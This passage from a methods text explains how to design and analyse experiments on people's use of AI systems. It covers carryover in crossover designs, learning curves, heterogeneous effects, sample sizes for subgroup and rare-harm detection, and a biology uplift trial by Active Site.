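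*n* / (1 + 2 × the sum of the autocorrelations at all distances)

If the correlation is 0.9 between neighbouring choices, 0.81 between choices two steps apart, and so on, the denominator is 19, and 1,000 choices carry about as much information as 53 independent samples. Researchers also discard the early choices, which still depend on the starting figure, and run several chains from different starting points to check that they reach the same region.

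Some experiments spread the work by passing a chain from one person to the next. A careless participant then changes what everyone after her sees. The unit of analysis is therefore the chain, and ten people who share one chain count as a single observation when judging whether the result would repeat.

### Algorithms that learn from everyone

A chatbot company might test two versions and send more users to whichever is doing better. Fewer people then get the worse version, but simple averages become biased. Suppose version A succeeds half the time, and the algorithm tries it on a second person only if it succeeds with the first. A's average will be 0 half the time, when it fails with the first person. It will be 1 a quarter of the time, when both trials succeed, and 0.5 a quarter of the time, when only the first does. The expected average is therefore 0.375, although A's true success rate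 is 0.5. The estimate is too low because the algorithm collects more data to correct a lucky start but not an unlucky one. Nie and colleagues showed in 2018 that many common adaptive methods have this downward bias.

When an algorithm uses earlier responses to assign later participants, ordinary confidence intervals can fail even with large samples. Zhang, Janson and Murphy showed in 2020 that when two versions are equally good, the share of people assigned to each may never settle, and the usual test statistic doesn't follow the normal distribution that the test assumes. This matters because a false positive can occur only when the versions are equally good. If the algorithm changes its assignments only between batches of participants, they recommend estimating the effect within each batch, standardising the estimates and then combining them.

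Another approach weights each response by one divided by the probability that the person would get the version they saw. If a user who got A had a 20% chance of getting it, her result counts five times, to represent similar users who got B. This removes the bias if the researchers recorded the probabilities and none was zero, so it doesn't work in the two-person example, where A had no chance of being assigned after a failure. The weights can also become very large when a version is almost never assigned. Hadad and colleagues (2021) adjust the weights to keep the variance stable, which restores valid confidence intervals under suitable conditions.

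A harder problem arises when a system learns from many people and keeps interacting with them. A health app, for example, might use everyone's reactions to decide when to send each user a reminder. One user's reactions can then affect the reminders other users get, and clustering by person doesn't account for this. In later work on repeated interactions, Zhang, Janson and Murphy add a term to the variance for uncertainty in what the algorithm has learned. Their method requires a record of the algorithm's updates, which a company may not share for a commercial chatbot.

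This correction still treats the learning rule as given. If the question is whether a learning chatbot is better than a frozen one, 1,000 people sharing one learning chatbot provide only one run of the learning process. An unusual group of early users could have changed what it learned. Researchers can instead run ten separate copies with 100 people each and compare them with ten groups that use the frozen chatbot. But a copy that learns from 100 people may behave quite differently from one that learns from 1,000, so this experiment estimates the benefit of learning from 100 people.

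## Learning, order and carryover

The corrections for clustering account for the similarity among a person's responses, but not for their order. By the tenth medical scenario, a participant reads faster, writes better messages and may be tired of the task. At least five things can change during a study, and they need different remedies.

| What changes | Example | How to separate it |
|---|---|---|
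| Skill at the task | She spots the important symptoms sooner | Add a group that practises without AI |
| Skill with the system | She learns to paste in the whole scenario | Give her a new kind of task with the same system |
| Knowledge of the test | She notices that dull scenarios usually hide an emergency | Use new questions that break the pattern |
| Fatigue | She stops reading long replies | Shorten the session or add breaks |
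| The system itself | The chatbot remembers that she misses warning signs | Erase its memory for a random half of users |

Skill at the task helps a participant with any system, and skill with one chatbot may help her with another. Knowledge of the test helps her only inside the experiment, so researchers nearly always want to exclude its effect from the estimate.

### The two-period crossover

If everyone uses system A and then system B, an improvement with B could come from the system or from practice. In a *two-period crossover*, half of the participants are randomly assigned to use A and then B, and the other half use B and then A. Psychologists call this balancing of orders *counterbalancing*.

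Let τ_A be the average score of people who use A in the first half, and τ_B the average score of those who use B. Let π be the change between halves that everyone shares, such as the gain from practice minus the loss from fatigue. *Carryover* is the effect of an earlier condition on the same person's behaviour in a later one. Let λ_A be the carryover from using A first, and λ_B the carryover from using B first.

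| Order | First half | Second half | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A then B | τ_A | τ_B + π + λ_A | τ_A − τ_B − π − λ_A |
| B then A | τ_B | τ_A + π + λ_B | τ_A − τ_B + π + λ_B |

The crossover estimate is the average of the last column:

(τ_A − τ_B) − (λ_A − λ_B)/2

The shared trend π cancels, which is the purpose of counterbalancing. Carryover cancels only if it is the same for both systems. Otherwise the estimate is biased by half the difference between the two carryovers, however many people take part. *Large-Sample Confidence Intervals for the Treatment Difference in a Two-Period Crossover Trial* (Kabaila and Giri, 2008) starts from a model with the same bias.

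Suppose A is working with a chatbot and B is working alone. In the first half, people score 70% with the chatbot and 60% alone, so the true benefit is 10 points. Practice adds 4 points for everyone in the second half. But people who started with the chatbot did less of the thinking themselves, and score 8 points lower working alone than they otherwise would. Working alone first has no effect beyond the shared practice.

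People who start with the chatbot score 70% with it and then 60 + 4 − 8 = 56% without it. Those who start without it score 60% and then 70 + 4 = 74% with it. Both orders show a benefit of 14 points, 4 more than the true benefit. They agree only because the 8-point loss from carryover happens to be twice the 4-point gain from practice, so their agreement is not evidence that the estimate is correct.

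### Why testing for carryover first misleads

One remedy is to check the data for carryover by comparing the groups' total scores. The two scores add up to 126 for people who had the chatbot first and 134 for the others, and the 8-point gap equals the difference in carryover. From the 1960s, statisticians recommended a two-stage procedure based on this comparison. If the totals differed significantly, researchers were to discard the second half of the data and compare the groups on the first half alone. Otherwise, they were to use all the data.

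The statistician Peter Freeman showed in 1989 that this procedure fails. One reason is that the test is weak, because each person's total includes her general ability, which the crossover was supposed to remove. Suppose 100 people take part, their usual accuracy has a standard deviation of 15 points, and each half's score varies around that usual accuracy with the same standard deviation. The gap in totals then has a standard error of 7.3 points. Even at a lenient 10% significance level, the test fails to detect the 8-point carryover about 71% of the time. The researchers then report the biased estimate with a standard error of 2.1 points, and their 95% interval contains the true benefit 53% of the time.

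The procedure also causes errors when there is no carryover. If the abler people happen to start with A, both their totals and their first-half scores with A are higher. The test therefore tends to find "carryover" when chance has also distorted the first-half comparison, which the researchers then switch to. With the same variation between people and two equally good systems, researchers find a false difference in about 37% of the studies where they switch. Over all studies, the false-positive rate is about 8% instead of 5%.

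As Kabaila and Giri recount, Freeman called the procedure "too potentially misleading to be of practical use", and statisticians now widely accept his judgment. Yet Senn (2022), in *Viewpoint*, still encountered the procedure more than thirty years after Freeman's criticism and wrote a simulation to show again why nobody should use it.

Researchers should choose the analysis before they see the data. If they expect carryover, they can plan to compare only the first halves, or add a group that works alone in both halves. In the second half, this group and the group that had the chatbot first are both working alone, so any difference between them must come from what they did in the first half. Several recent experiments on AI use have this structure.

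### What AI use leaves behind

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied programmers learning Trio, a Python library that none of them knew. According to Anthropic's account of the experiment, the 52 mostly junior engineers did a ten-minute warm-up without AI, then had up to 35 minutes to build two features. One of the two groups had an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, which they had known about in advance.

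The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%. With so few people, the 95% interval for the gap runs from roughly 4 to 30 points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that chance could explain. Some people in that group spent up to 11 minutes writing queries, which partly explains why they didn't save more time. The gap in quiz scores was largest on questions about finding errors. People without AI had made more errors while working, and Anthropic suggests that fixing these errors taught them how to debug.

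Scores varied widely with how participants used the assistant. The four who had it do all the coding averaged 39%, while the seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65%. But participants chose how to use it, so the experiment can't show that telling the others to ask conceptual questions would have raised their scores.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) looked at tasks that most adults have already met, unlike a quiz on a new library, which measures what people failed to learn. In the first experiment, people solved 12 fraction problems, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The experimenters then removed the sidebar without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The AI group solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the comparison group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

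This 17-point gap is too large because of how Liu and colleagues excluded people. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying from GPT-5. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of 163 people from the comparison group and 6 of 191 from the AI group. They noticed the problem and ran a second experiment that excluded people based on a test taken before anyone had AI. The gap shrank to 6 points (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found a gap of 13 points.

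Using a chatbot for ten to fifteen minutes can lower people's performance immediately afterwards, though probably by less than the first experiment suggested. Nobody tested whether the effect lasts until the next day. Payment didn't depend on correct answers, so people had little reason to persist once the chatbot was gone.

Participants can also carry over the work they produced earlier in a study. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a variant of noughts and crosses. One group used an agent that edited their code, and the other used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The agent group built a more accurate game but did much worse on questions about their own code. Everyone then had 20 minutes to extend their game using only the chatbot. The agent group did slightly better, despite understanding their code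 less, because they started from better code.

Balepur and colleagues report that the advantage reverses when they control for the accuracy of the first game. The agent changed that accuracy, making it a post-treatment variable, so we can't infer from the reversal how the agent affected people's ability to extend code. The comprehension result doesn't have this problem.

*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of carryover within a single task. Twenty students read six pieces of Java code, three of them with help from Google's Gemini, and answered questions on each without AI. Throughout, a small motor on the shoulder or arm vibrated every few seconds, and the student pressed a button in response. Slower presses mean the main task is taking up more attention. Presses were 12.7% slower when students read with AI than when they read without it. They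 were still 6.9% slower during the questions that followed, when the AI was gone, although the answers were just as accurate. The evidence for the 6.9% figure is weaker than its p-value of 0.007 suggests, because the statistical model had no random slope to let the effect of AI vary between students.

These results all suggest that a within-subject comparison of AI with no AI could overstate the AI's benefit, because people who have just used AI may do worse alone than they otherwise would. If the 6-point gap from the second fractions experiment were the only carryover, a crossover on those problems would overstate the benefit by 3 points. METR's trials, which switched AI on and off from task to task, could have the same bias if programmers understood less of the code that AI had written for them.

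### Power against contamination

Without carryover, a between-subject study needs 2/(1 − ρ) times as many participants as a within-subject study for the same precision. Here ρ is the correlation between a person's scores in the two halves of the within-subject study, after allowing for the treatment and the trend. The between-subject study needs four times as many participants if ρ is 0.5 and ten times as many if ρ is 0.8.

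Carryover can cancel this advantage. In the example with 100 people, the crossover estimate has a bias of 4 points and a standard error of 2.1, so its typical error is √(4² + 2.1²) ≈ 4.5 points. Comparing only the first halves uses half the data but has no bias, so its typical error equals its standard error of 4.2 points, slightly less than the crossover's.

The crossover can still be better at detecting that *some* effect exists. According to *Using the Maximum Test Statistic in the Two-Period Crossover Clinical Trial*, Willan and Pater showed in 1986 that it has more power than a first-half comparison as long as the carryover, as a share of the treatment effect, is below

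2 − √(2(1 − ρ))

For ρ = 0.5 the limit is 1, so carryover that shrinks the estimate would have to be as large as the effect before the crossover lost its advantage in detecting the effect. But detecting an effect is easier than measuring it, and decisions about releasing a model usually depend on how large the effect is.

Kabaila and Giri compared the designs for researchers who suspect there is no carryover but aren't sure. They built a confidence interval that is shorter when the data are consistent with no carryover and keeps its 95% coverage even if there is carryover. They also capped how much longer the interval could get in bad cases. Under those conditions, and with large samples, measuring twice as many people once each was better than the crossover unless lasting differences between people had more than about 11.6 times the variance of the remaining noise. This comparison holds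 the number of measurements fixed, so the crossover may still be better value if recruiting a doctor costs far more than keeping her for another hour.

Greenwald's 1976 paper on within-subject designs distinguishes practice and carryover from *sensitisation*, in which seeing several conditions makes participants notice what the experimenter is varying. Charness, Gneezy and Kuhn (2012) noted that participants who see both conditions may guess the hypothesis and act to suit it. Someone who rates a warm chatbot and then a neutral one may also call the second cold only because of the contrast.

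Comparing ratings from separate groups can also be misleading. Michael Birnbaum showed in 1999 that people asked how large the number 9 is gave higher ratings than a separate group gave to 221, presumably because the two groups had different comparisons in mind. If two groups each rate a different chatbot 7 out of 10, they may mean different things by a 7. Accuracy scores don't have this problem, because the answer key is the same for everyone.

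Greenwald also argued that the choice of design should depend on the setting researchers want to learn about. People who switch between chatbots all day do experience contrast and carryover, so a design that includes these effects can be more realistic. A crossover with different questions in each half seems a sensible default for comparing two similar chatbots. Separate groups are safer for comparing AI with no AI, because there is now direct evidence that the two conditions have different carryover effects.

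A break between the two halves of the experiment, which drug researchers call a *washout period*, helps with fatigue and mood. It does little to remove what participants learned in the first half, such as how to write a good prompt, because they don't forget it during a short break.

### First use and practised use

So far this section has treated learning as a nuisance, but it can also be the subject of the study. Suppose a task takes 20 minutes with system A at first and 15 after long practice, while with system B it takes 25 minutes at first and 10 after long practice. If the remaining room for improvement halves with each session, the two systems tie at 17.5 minutes in the second session, and B is faster from the third. A one-session experiment would correctly show that A is better for new users, but it would mislead a company choosing software for its staff to use regularly.

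Safety studies often need to measure how people perform after they have learned to use the tool. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that complete novices may show little uplift because they can't use the tool, and that the same people might succeed after six months of learning. Another said that retesting the same people six months later isn't a clean comparison, because the world will have changed too. Testing a second group who are new to AI at that later date would help separate the effect of learning from those other changes, but such people may be hard to find by then.

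Researchers usually study practised use by including a *run-in period*, in which participants practise before the measurements that count. Interviewees also suggested introductory training. Many experiments include a short run-in for a narrower purpose. In Balepur's study, for example, agent users got five minutes with the chatbot before the second task, so that unfamiliarity with the tool wouldn't be mistaken for poor understanding of the code.

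A run-in changes the estimand, because the average now covers people who have practised. Researchers must also decide whether to randomise before or after it. If they randomise afterwards, people who quit during practice can't make the groups differ, but everyone must practise on the same thing, and practising on A favours A. If each group practises on its own system, randomisation has to come first, and a frustrating system can then drive away its weaker users before measurement begins. Having each group practise on its own system usually fits the research question better, as long as researchers measure outcomes for the people who quit or at least report how many quit in each group.

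### Following the same users

How long a run-in should be depends on how fast people change. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. Individuals hardly changed, with their sentences growing by 6% to 10% and the share of tasks they completed rising by at most 2%. Users as a whole wrote longer sentences as the months passed and moved towards more complex tasks. Most of this overall trend came from new users who behaved differently from the start, not from individuals learning.

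Hicke and Tomlinson also cite work by Zhu and colleagues, who concluded that people's ways of phrasing requests form within their first three to five conversations. That suggests that a run-in of a few sessions may be enough to get past first impressions, that waiting six months won't by itself produce skilled users, and that a study of expert use needs to teach people. But these are records of ordinary use, in which nobody scored the users or showed them better methods. The measure of completed tasks is also unreliable, since two human annotators agreed on it only 62% of the time.

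Participants' ratings can change much more than their habits. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a Llama model that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for friendship. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. After the first conversation, they rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points, because engagement ratings had fallen by about 0.17 points per session for the warm versions and risen by about 0.19 for the cold ones. Ratings of helpfulness hardly changed.

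Developers often train chatbots on people's preferences after a single conversation. On this evidence, those preferences overstate how engaging people will find a warm chatbot a month later. A crossover with one session per system would not have found this, because it doesn't measure how people's responses to the same system change over time.

### Why an averaged curve can misdescribe everyone

A learning-curve model summarises improvement in a few numbers. A common one gives the time taken in session *n* as

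*T*(*n*) = *a* + *b* × e^(−*cn*)

Here *a* is the time the person eventually settles at, *b* sets how much she can improve, and *c* is how quickly she closes the gap. Researchers can compare *a* between systems to estimate how fast people will be with each one after practice. With only three or four sessions, though, many values of *a* fit the data almost equally well, so the estimate depends mostly on the chosen formula.

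Fitting the formula to group averages causes a further error. Suppose ten users start at 40% accuracy, and in each of ten sessions one more of them discovers a good trick, such as asking the chatbot what information it is missing, which raises that user's accuracy to 90% from then on. Average accuracy climbs by 5 points per session, although each user improved by 50 points in a single session. A manager looking at the averages might pay for another practice session for everyone, when telling people the trick would help far more.

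In experiments where people and animals learn a rule, an average learning curve can hide how individuals learned. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* describes this problem and cites an early warning by the psychologist William Estes that an infinite variety of individual curves could produce the same average. One response is to align people's curves at the session in which each person first did well, which keeps sudden jumps visible. But a person can do well in one session by luck, so this method tends to show jumps even in people who learn gradually.

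Averages also mislead when everyone learns smoothly but at different speeds. Suppose two users each start 10 minutes above their eventual best time. One halves that gap every session, and the other cuts it by a tenth. Their average gap goes from 10 minutes to 7, 5.3 and 4.3, which are drops of 30%, 24% and 19%. The group's learning appears to slow down even though each person's rate is constant.

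Averaging learning curves across people can produce a group curve with a different shape from the individual ones. In *Dominant hand, non-dominant hand, or both*, trainees practised surgical knots over 69 repetitions. Most individual curves fitted a model with a single rate of learning, while the group curves fitted one with a fast phase and a slow phase. *Refining the Law of Practice* attributes the well-known power law of practice to the same averaging. Psychologists long described practice with this law, in which improvement keeps slowing down, but an exponential curve fits individuals better. The paper also proposes a curve for people who improve slowly at first.

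Fitting a separate curve to each person avoids averaging across people, but makes noise look like differences between them. Kirk and colleagues grouped participants by whether their liking for the chatbot and their distress at parting from it rose or fell. They put 23% in the worrying group, whose liking fell while their distress rose. If someone's true trend is nearly flat, their group depends on chance, so 23% may be a poor estimate of the group's true size. The comparison between randomised groups is sounder, because this noise affects all of them. It implies one extra person in the worrying group for every 23 who got a warm version of the chatbot instead of a cold one.

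### When the system adapts too

A system can adapt to its user within a single conversation. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had 266 people either read a fixed statement or debate a chatbot on a controversial topic. People's opinions barely moved, but the chatbot's stated position shifted towards theirs. Both sides moved more when the chatbot had personal information about the user. Measuring only people's opinions would have shown almost no influence and missed the chatbot's larger shift.

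Many chatbots also store memories between conversations, which can cause carryover. If a participant works on a case in the first half and the chatbot uses stored details of it in the second, her score partly reflects the earlier condition even if she has forgotten everything. White and colleagues prevented this by opening a new chat in a private browser window for every task. That suits a study of one-off use, but it removes the stored memories that regular users have.

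Kirk and colleagues instead randomised memory, giving some participants a model with access to their earlier chats. Participants noticed the difference, rating the model's memory at 84 out of 100 with access and 33 without, but access had no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the model. The study tested social and political chat with a 2024 model, and memory may matter more for work that builds on earlier sessions.

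To separate the user's learning from the system's, researchers can erase the system's memory for a random half of participants after, for example, ten sessions. Suppose newcomers score 60%, practised users score 70% with the memory erased, and practised users score 78% with it intact. The 18-point gain may not divide neatly into 10 points from the user's learning and 8 from the system's memory, because practised users may have stopped mentioning their allergies once the chatbot had them stored. Erasing the memory would then also disrupt a habit that had worked well. Letting these users continue with the erased system for a few more sessions would show how much of the 8 points they can recover by explaining themselves again.

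## Differences between users

An average learning curve or an average effect may not describe any individual user. *Effect heterogeneity* is variation between people in how much a system helps or harms them. It is separate from variation in baseline skill, which is how well people do without the system. Suppose a chatbot raises a weak student's score from 40% to 50% and a strong student's from 80% to 90%. Their baseline skill differs by 40 points, but the effect is 10 points for both. Two other students might each score 60% alone, but 50% and 80% with the chatbot. Their baseline skill is the same, but the effect is a loss of 10 points for one and a gain of 20 for the other.

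Differences in how much people use a system can look like differences in its effect. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a field experiment that gave customer-service agents at Alibaba access to an AI tool. The usage rate was 39.3% among the fifth of agents with the lowest earlier customer ratings and 18.3% among the top fifth. If using the tool raised any agent's score by 10 points, access would raise the bottom fifth's average by 3.9 points and the top fifth's by 1.8. Weaker agents would seem to benefit about twice as much, even though using the tool had the same effect on everyone. The study therefore estimates the effect of use within each fifth, as well as the effect of access.

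### When an average of zero hides gains and losses

Suppose half of all users score 40% on a test without a chatbot and the other half score 60%. The chatbot raises the first half to 60% and lowers the second half to 40%. The average effect is zero, even though every user's score changes by 20 points.

In a between-subject trial, both groups then contain equal numbers of people scoring 40% and 60%, so their averages and spreads match. The results look the same as if the chatbot had no effect on anyone, and a larger trial would only estimate the same two distributions more precisely.

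A difference in spread between the groups sometimes shows that the effect differs between people. If everyone scored 50% alone, and the chatbot moved half of them to 70% and half to 30%, the scores would vary more in the chatbot group. But equal spread doesn't show that the effect is the same for everyone, as the first example makes clear.

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, works out what a trial can reveal about the share of people harmed by a new system when each person either succeeds or fails. A person is harmed if she would have succeeded without the system but fails with it. If 50% of people succeed with the system and 50% succeed without it, the share harmed could be anything from 0 to 50%. More data won't narrow that range, because nobody sees the same person's outcome under both conditions.

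Information collected before the trial can narrow it. Among people with the same measured characteristics, let *p*₀ be the success rate without the system and *p*₁ the rate with it. The share harmed is

at least *p*₀ − *p*₁ (or zero, if that is negative), and at most the smaller of *p*₀ and 1 − *p*₁

The upper limit holds because everyone harmed would succeed without the system and fails with it, so the harmed can't outnumber either group. Suppose half the users are beginners, whose success rate rises from 20% to 40%, and half are experts, whose rate falls from 80% to 60%. The overall rate is 50% with or without the system, but at least 20% of experts are harmed, or 10% of all users. At most, 20% of beginners and 40% of experts are harmed, or 30% of all users. Asking users about their experience therefore narrows the range from 0–50% to 10–30%, before allowing for sampling error.

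### Measuring the effect on one person

Researchers can also estimate the effect on one person by testing her many times in each condition, if they can keep carryover small. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, used data from 140 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. For each possible finding, the radiologist gave a probability from 0 to 100, and the researchers measured how far it was from the correct one. Without AI, radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. AI reduced one radiologist's error by 1.4 points and increased another's by 1.3.

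The extremes of such a range are unreliable. Suppose 140 people each answer 30 questions with AI and 30 without, and everyone has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly whether or not they use AI. The standard error of one person's measured effect is √(2 × 0.25 / 30), or about 13 points. Luck alone would typically give someone an apparent gain of more than 30 points and someone else a similar loss.

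Yu and colleagues therefore pulled each radiologist's estimate towards the average, by an amount that depended on how noisy the estimates were. After this adjustment, the half who benefited more still improved by 0.47 points on average, while the other half got worse by 0.36. The overall average was close to zero, as in the example above. The difference that remained after the adjustment is better evidence than the extremely small p-value that Yu and colleagues report for the two halves. The p-value adds little because sorting people by the effect itself produces two different halves even from pure noise.

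They then looked for traits that could predict who would benefit, but years of experience, specialising in chest radiology and familiarity with AI tools did not do so reliably. The AI's mistakes mattered more, since inaccurate predictions made radiologists less accurate. The measured effect of AI on a person therefore depends partly on which cases she gets.

Unaided skill didn't reliably predict the effect either. If AI has no effect and two people both have a true accuracy of 60%, one might by luck score 50% unaided and the other 70%. With AI, both will probably score about 60%, so the first seems to gain 10 points and the second seems to lose 10. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. Yu and colleagues avoided it by measuring skill on one set of patients and the effect of AI on another. When they used the same patients for both, a strong but spurious link appeared. Any claim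 that AI helps the weakest people most therefore depends on how the researchers measured skill. The Alibaba study used ratings from before the agents had the tool.

### Why subgroup differences need so many people

Most studies look for heterogeneity by comparing subgroups, such as novices and experts. The difference between the effects in two subgroups is called an *interaction*, and the average effect over everyone is the *main effect*. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2023) explains why interactions are hard to detect.

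Let *N* people take part, half of them with the system, and let individual scores have a standard deviation of σ. The main effect is the difference between two averages of *N*/2 people each:

standard error = √(σ²/(*N*/2) + σ²/(*N*/2)) = 2σ/√*N*

If half the people are novices and half are experts, the interaction is a difference between two differences. It uses four averages of *N*/4 people each:

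standard error = √(4 × σ²/(*N*/4)) = 4σ/√*N*

For the same sample size, the standard error of an interaction is twice that of the main effect. If the interaction is also half the size of the main effect, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter as large. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of this ratio, so it is 16 times as large.

The figure of 16 assumes that the interaction is half the size of the main effect. The table below assumes accuracy near 50%, 80% power and an average gain of 20 percentage points. About 200 people in total are enough to detect that average gain.

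| Gain for novices | Gain for experts | Difference | People needed to detect the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 15 points | 10 points | about 3,100 |
| 30 points | 10 points | 20 points | about 780 |
| 40 points | 0 points | 40 points | about 200 |

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* says that testing an interaction takes about four times the sample needed to test a main effect. That figure matches the second row, where experts gain only a third as much as novices. Researchers who expect a smaller difference between the two groups would need the sample size in the first row.

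A trial with 80% power for the main effect has only about 10% power for an interaction half as large. Estimates of such an interaction that reach significance are, on average, about three times its true size, because only an overestimate can be significant. This is one reason subgroup findings often fail to replicate.

Another reason is that researchers can try many subgroups. If a system affects everyone equally and researchers test 20 unrelated traits, the chance of at least one significant interaction is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The research methods blog Data Colada gives a humorous example of a disappointing result that becomes significant once somebody splits the sample by father's age. It also describes the common error of claiming an interaction because an effect is significant in one group and not in the other, even though the two effects may be almost the same size.

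To guard against these mistakes, *Principles and Guidelines* recommends naming the subgroups before the trial, testing the interaction itself, and labelling any later discoveries as exploratory.

TFD's exploratory reanalysis of METR's second programming trial involved a lot of judgment. The 12% speed-up applies to tasks where programmers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, compared with 5% on the rest. TFD first treated the predicted saving as a continuous variable and got odd results, then chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it seemed to produce a bigger difference.

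METR's interval for the 47 new programmers extended about 12 points either way. A comparison between two equal halves of their tasks would have an interval roughly twice as wide, so a 7-point difference could easily be chance. TFD also used a model in which the effect varied by programmer. The average speed-up was 7% and the largest individual estimate was 25%, but with about 14 tasks per person, the largest of 57 estimates is an unreliable measure of anyone's true speed-up.

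TFD then made a deliberately high guess at the effect of missing data. If half of all tasks and programmers had stayed out of the trial, and these resembled the ones that AI helped most, the speed-up would be about 20%. The reanalysis is most useful for planning, because it suggests a subgroup that METR could specify in advance next time.

### Rare harms and vulnerable users

Some heterogeneity involves so few people that no subgroup comparison will find it. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms a small share *p* of its users. If users are independent, the chance that a study of *n* people sees no harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that the study leaves plausible, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3, and because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* for small rates,

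*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The *rule of three* implies that if 300 people use a chatbot and none is harmed, the true rate of harm could still be about 1%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 people, and ruling out 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000. If a chatbot has 100 million users, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 10,000 people harmed.

The limit is much weaker for a vulnerable minority. If 2% of people are prone to a particular mental illness, a study of 300 contains about six of them. If none of the six is harmed, the true rate among vulnerable users could still be as high as 39%. (The rule of three gives 50%, but it is inaccurate for samples this small.) To bring the limit down to 1%, researchers would need 300 vulnerable participants, which means recruiting them deliberately or testing about 15,000 people from the general population. A study that excludes vulnerable people for ethical reasons provides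 no direct evidence about them, however large it is.

The rule also assumes that researchers notice every harm. If their questionnaire catches only half of the cases, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. *n* must also count independent units. If harm depends mostly on the person, and 30 people have ten harmless conversations each, the limit is still near 10% of people.

Many harms also occur without any chatbot, so counting them among users doesn't show how many the chatbot caused. If 1% of people become severely depressed during an ordinary month, detecting a rise to 2% takes about 2,300 people in each group. A trial of several hundred people can show that a chatbot is not harming a large share of its users, but it isn't evidence that the chatbot is safe for vulnerable people.

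### The Active Site trial

In safety work, the people who matter most may be the few who gain an unusual amount from AI. A 2025 trial by the research organisation Active Site shows how hard they are to study. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience tried to do laboratory biology. Biosecurity researchers worry that AI could give novices dangerous practical skills, and models had already begun to beat experts on written tests.

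The participants, mostly undergraduates, came to a laboratory near Boston for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models ran without the usual safety classifiers. Everyone worked alone on five tasks without human instruction. Participants used the study's laptops and phones, which blocked AI tools for the group without AI. The assessors didn't know who had used AI.

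The main outcome was finishing three core tasks, which four people with AI (5.2%) and five people without AI (6.6%) did. For cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), the success rates were 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without. The p-value was 0.059 in a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit. A two-sided test would have shown even weaker evidence.

So few people finished the core tasks that the main comparison is too imprecise to show whether AI helped or hurt. According to the confidence interval, the chance of success with AI could be anywhere from a quarter of the chance without it to 2.6 times that chance. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they saw in the comparison group, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds.

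After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked. A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than none, though the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. All of these results are for AI models from mid-2025, which are well behind those of late 2026.

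The researchers checked whether the effect on cell culture depended on participants' traits. Prior experience with AI did not significantly moderate the effect (p = 0.12), and neither did biology experience or nonverbal reasoning. But the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference of plausible size. By the reasoning above, a comparison of two equal halves of the sample would reach 80% power only if their effects differed by about 44 points, so these results are almost no evidence that AI helped everyone equally.

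The nonverbal reasoning result also illustrates the error that Data Colada describes. Reasoning scores significantly predicted success in the internet group (p = 0.020) but not in the AI group (p = 0.075). However, the odds ratios were nearly identical (1.95 and 1.84), and the direct test of the interaction gave p = 0.90. Hong and colleagues rightly concluded that there was no sign of a difference.

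Participants' limited skill with AI may have reduced its benefit. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before random assignment, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, even though a photograph could have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may also lack the knowledge to recognise wrong answers. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

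Using AI more didn't predict success either, but nobody assigned participants to heavy use, so weaker participants may have asked for more help. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) has a similar problem in its finding that students who engaged little with an AI assistant didn't improve significantly, and sometimes did worse than students without one. The natural comparison is with students in the group without an assistant who would have engaged little with one, but researchers can't observe who they are and can only try to predict it from what they knew about students beforehand.

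*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects statistical power as a goal. After trial runs with volunteers, it concludes that uplift studies should describe how AI changes people's behaviour, because regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. Describing behaviour produced some of the most useful findings of the Active Site trial, such as the unused image feature. But transcripts alone can't show whether people would have done just as well with YouTube, which a government needs to know to decide whether a model adds to a risk.

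### Who takes part

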